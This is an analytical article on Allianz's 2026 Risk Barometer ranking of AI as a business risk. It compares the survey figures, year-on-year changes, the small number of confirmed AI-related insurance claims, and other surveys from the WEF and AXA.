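The operational worries are that AI systems will fail or behave in unintended ways, interrupt business, or pass errors along a chain of automated steps. For example, an AI tool that misreads an order could lead a second system to buy the wrong parts. The legal worries are liability for harm caused by AI and penalties for breaking new rules. The reputational worries include misinformation, data breaches, unethical uses of AI, and biased decisions about customers or employees.

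Allianz Commercial attributes these groups to respondents "across the survey", without naming a question. The groups closely resemble the three examples printed with the AI option. Allianz may have drawn on answers it did not publish, but a vote for AI could not show which example a respondent had in mind.

Much of the remaining detail comes from Allianz managers. Ludovic Subran said respondents saw misinformation as a rapidly growing risk, but didn't say what share of them did. Alexandra Braun of Allianz Commercial, quoted by Springer Professional, said AI works with some autonomy, so its results can be wrong or made up, and discriminatory results can lead to lawsuits and bad press. Michael Bruch raised the possibility of an AI bubble, and Rishi Baviskar said many organisations still lacked the necessary skills. Many respondents probably share these concerns, but the survey figures don't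 show whether they do.

| Statement in the 2026 AI chapter | Published support |
|---|---|
| The main AI risks are operational, legal and reputational | No percentages |
| Misinformation is a rapidly growing risk | Subran's comment, no percentages |
| AI governance is the most urgent technology priority within environmental, social and governance (ESG) work | An order of priorities, no percentages |
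| 44% see more benefits than risks in AI | Question with 1,084 respondents |
| 49% say their company is investing in education and retraining | Question with 1,084 respondents |
| 47% expect to need moderate investment and 43% high investment | Cyber question with 1,395 respondents |

Allianz Commercial's AI chapter cites the investment percentages as a sign of "the expanding operational burden of AI adoption", but they do not measure that burden. In the cyber chapter, the same figures come from a question about the investment needed to protect against cyber incidents, "including increasing AI-driven threats". The question had 1,395 respondents, which matches the number who chose cyber incidents. A company that uses no AI might still need to spend more on security because criminals use it, so the answers reveal little about the cost of adopting AI. Allianz also gives no earlier figure that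 would show the burden expanding.

The workforce answers are better supported, but they describe companies' actions rather than fears. Allianz asked how companies were addressing the effect of automation on their workforce and let respondents choose up to three actions.

| Action | Share of 1,084 respondents |
|---|---|
| Investing in education, retraining and upskilling | 49% |
| Reshaping roles around adaptability and joint problem-solving | 45% |
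| Eliminating low-skilled roles and replacing them with high-skilled ones | 40% |
| Recruiting people with specialist skills | 35% |
| Setting up governance for the ethical side of automation, such as privacy and job losses | 33% |

The 40% figure does not show how many jobs companies are cutting, or whether the people who lose them get the new jobs. A third of respondents chose governance, which is low given that Allianz lists better AI governance among the three things companies are focusing on. But respondents could choose only three answers, so some may have left governance out because their company already had it in place.

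### More benefits than risks?

In both 2025 and 2026, Allianz asked respondents whether AI was bringing their industry more benefits or more risks.

| Answer | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| More benefits than risks | 50% | 44% |
| More risks than benefits | 15% | 19% |
| Neither positive nor negative | 35% | 12% |
| Don't know yet | No such answer | 25% |
| Number of respondents | 1,450 | 1,084 |

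Opinion seems to have turned against AI, though Allianz apparently did not put the same question to the same kind of people in both years. The 6-point fall in the first row and the 4-point rise in the second exceed their margins of error of about 4 and 3 points, but those margins don't account for differences in the question or the respondents.

Allianz seems to have put its question about AI to people worried about cyber incidents in 2025 and to the 1,084 people who chose AI in 2026. It reports 1,450 respondents to the question in 2025, which is 38.4% of the 3,778 people in the survey and matches the 38% who chose cyber incidents. Allianz Commercial also reports 1,450 respondents to a question about the cyber threats that companies feared most, and it printed the AI answers in its cyber chapter. Only about 378 people chose new technologies that year, too few to account for the 1,450. The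 2026 group would probably be warier of AI even if nobody had changed their mind between the two surveys.

The new answer, "don't know yet", also makes the 2026 result hard to compare with the 2025 one. If everyone who chose it would otherwise have chosen "neither", the 2026 result would have been 44% for more benefits, 19% for more risks and 37% for neither, which is fairly close to 2025. If they would have split in the same proportions as everyone else, it would have been about 59%, 25% and 16%. The share choosing more benefits would then have risen by 9 points instead of falling by 6. Nobody can tell from the published figures which assumption is closer to the truth, so the two results do not form a trend.

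Allianz Commercial does not compare the two sets of answers directly. It writes that "a rising share" of organisations sees AI as a distinct and increasingly complex risk, but the chart it cites shows only the 2026 answers and does not cover that point. It also describes the 44% as almost half of all the survey's respondents, but 44% of 1,084 is about 477 people, or 14% of the full panel. Respondents outside the 1,084 were apparently never asked.

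Among the 2026 respondents who named AI as a top-three risk, more than twice as many saw more benefits than risks as saw the reverse. Respondents could evidently consider AI a major risk and still think it good for business, and many may have worried about using it badly.

### Few confirmed losses

In July 2026, Allianz's *AI Risk* described the insurance claims picture as "relatively calm", with few losses clearly confirmed as AI-related. On 19 November, Allianz Commercial published a longer report, *Artificial intelligence: loss scenarios and claims developments*. According to the press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, on current claims data, AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers.

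AI ranked 2nd in the survey but outside the top 20 in claims, partly because companies can lose a great deal of money without having a claim to make. This is not specific to AI. Changes in legislation ranked 4th in the 2026 edition and market developments 10th, but ordinary business insurance rarely pays for losses from a new tariff or a stronger competitor, and it is also unlikely to pay for an AI project that never worked. A low number of claims therefore doesn't show that respondents were wrong to worry.

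The November report divides AI losses into four types. Hinton (2026) gives examples from the report in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*.

| Type of loss | AI's part in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | An AI system's error is the main cause | A crash victim claimed that a truck's driver-assistance system had missed a vehicle in its blind spot |
| AI-related | AI is a major factor in a wider legal or business dispute | Shareholders sue over "AI washing", in which a company overstates what its AI can do |
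| AI-accelerated | AI helps criminals work faster or more convincingly | The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million in 2024 after a deepfake video call deceived an employee in Hong Kong |
| AI-dependency | Something else starts the loss, and reliance on AI makes it worse | An outage disabled a retailer's AI-based stock and warehouse systems, and staff had to work on paper |

Allianz is already tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros. Its press release says that cases such as the vehicle accidents and shareholder lawsuits could cost the insurance industry around $100 million. This could mean the total for all cases or, as Hinton reports it, the cost of each one. The difference matters because there are so few confirmed losses.

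### Whether claims understate the risk

Michael Daum, who heads Allianz Commercial's centre for AI risks and claims, called the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Allianz argues this partly because AI's role in a loss may go unrecorded. Employees may use public AI tools without permission, or AI features built into ordinary software, so an investigator may never learn that AI played a part. Even when AI's role is known, the insurer may file the loss under cyber, product liability, crime, or directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which covers executives who are sued over their decisions. Most insurers are not yet set up to track AI claims separately.

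The point about poor records has outside support. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed its members about AI losses in mid-2025 because market claims data did not exist. Its members also sell insurance, but they need this data to set prices, so the lack of it is a practical problem for them.

Allianz has not published an estimate of how many claims it has misfiled, so a low count of confirmed AI losses could leave out many losses or very few. It could find out more by checking a random sample of closed claims for signs of AI. Allianz is developing a way to record AI claims by cause across all types of insurance, which should eventually provide better figures.

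Better records would also mostly move losses from one category to another. If Allianz found that AI had written the emails behind a tenth of its fraud claims, AI would rise in the list of causes, but the total cost of fraud would stay the same. Relabelling old claims would not show whether AI is causing losses that would not otherwise have happened, which is the more important question for a company.

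The answer also depends on how broadly Allianz defines an AI loss. AI did not cause the retailer's outage. Daum said that dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage itself, but a conventional stock system on the same platform would presumably have stopped too, and staff would still have picked the wrong products from paper lists. The loss seems to have resulted at least as much from poor backup plans as from AI.

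The argument about delay is stronger. Lawsuits can take years to settle, and companies are still working AI into their operations, so today's claims partly reflect how little AI they used a few years ago. Allianz cites the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which counted 179 reported AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. US investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025, and 22 in the first eight months of 2026, about twice the monthly rate of 2025.

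Both counts show more trouble involving AI, but neither measures insured losses. The number of incidents could grow because more people use AI or because journalists report more of its failures, even if each use is becoming safer. Growth in incidents also slowed, from 72% in 2024 to 48% in 2025. The investor lawsuits often concern what executives told shareholders about AI, so a rise in AI washing cases does not mean that AI systems are failing more often.

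Crime figures are also hard to interpret. According to Hinton, the FBI put Americans' losses from AI-related cybercrime at $893 million in 2025. Allianz Commercial cites an FBI total of $16.6 billion for all US cybercrime in 2024. The 2025 AI-related losses were equivalent to about 5% of the 2024 total, but the true share could be much higher because victims often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI.

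Past claims are least useful for judging rare, very large losses. Many companies rely on the same few AI models and data centres, and Bruch warned that a fault in one model could affect businesses around the world. If no such failure has happened yet, claims data will not include one. This is a good reason to take AI risk seriously despite the low number of claims, though it does not show how likely such a failure is.

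AI can also prevent losses, and a failed attack doesn't produce a claim. Allianz reports lower breach and interruption costs at organisations that use AI to detect attacks. According to its press release, a ransomware attack that ends in data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one that the victim contains early, which helps to explain the thousandfold difference in damage that Börsen-Zeitung reported in 2025. That comparison is mainly about stopping an attack in time and doesn't measure how much AI reduces the average loss.

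For the November report, Allianz and the trade publication The D&O Diary also surveyed 250 professionals in 25 countries, and 86% expected AI claims to have a major impact on D&O insurance. AI washing and data privacy tied as the top risk, with 28% each, followed by intellectual property disputes with 20%. These answers are more specific than anything Allianz published about AI worries in the Risk Barometer, but they are still expectations and cover only D&O insurance.

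Allianz has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they face hidden AI risks, because it sells cover for many of the resulting losses. It also advises companies to decide which AI risks to transfer, which usually means buying insurance. This interest does not make its argument wrong, but it does mean that the claim of a large hidden exposure needs better evidence than Allianz has provided. Its admission that AI is outside the top 20 is fairly credible because it does little to help sales.

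The press release attributes AI's rise from 10th to 2nd place to hidden losses and the speed at which small AI errors multiply. Respondents may have considered these dangers, but Allianz published no answers showing that they did. The explanation also leaves out the category's name change.

Most headlines followed Allianz's argument. Rosanes (2026), in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*, and Hinton both wrote of hidden losses. Netzwoche's *KI beschäftigt Versicherer mit Forderungen in Millionenhöhe* (2026), from Switzerland, emphasised claims in the millions but also said that AI's role was often hard to prove. The headline on a story from the German news agency dpa, published in Ostfriesen-Zeitung as *Folgeschäden des Fortschritts*, said that AI-related losses were growing rapidly. The published figures show rapid growth in incidents and lawsuits, but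 Allianz gave no yearly totals for losses.

### Other surveys

Other surveys can help show whether concern about AI grew outside Allianz's panel. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in the same month as the 2026 Risk Barometer, ranks risks by how severe experts from business, government, academia and civil society expect them to be. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th for the next two years but 5th for the next ten. It had ranked 6th on the ten-year list a year earlier, so it rose only one place in roughly the same period that Allianz's AI category rose eight.

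The two surveys differ too much for this to show that wording explains most of Allianz's result. The Forum asks about harm to the world, while Allianz asks about risks to business. The Forum also lists misinformation as a separate risk, which came 2nd in its two-year ranking, whereas Allianz gives it as an example of an AI risk. Someone worried about deepfakes would therefore add to AI's score in Allianz's survey, but probably to misinformation's score in the Forum's. A risk already in 6th place also has little room to rise.

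The French insurer AXA found a larger change. In Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), published in October, "AI and Big Data" rose from 4th to 1st among experts, overtaking climate change, and from 7th to 2nd among the public, behind climate change. Of the experts who ranked AI among their top risks, 54% considered it a rapidly emerging risk and only 9% (3% in Europe) thought public authorities were well prepared for it.

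AXA asks about emerging risks to society, and its category includes the use of large data sets, so its ranks are not directly comparable with Allianz's. But the rise among both experts and the public makes it more likely that concern about AI was growing generally. Ipsos compares the two years and mentions no change to the category's name, but Allianz did not mention renaming its own category in its press release either.

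In AXA's 2025 survey, experts ranked AI 4th, while Allianz's respondents ranked new technologies 10th that year. Part of the difference could be due to the panels and the other risks on the lists. Allianz's wording may also have contributed, because some people who were already worried about AI could have passed over an option called "New technologies".
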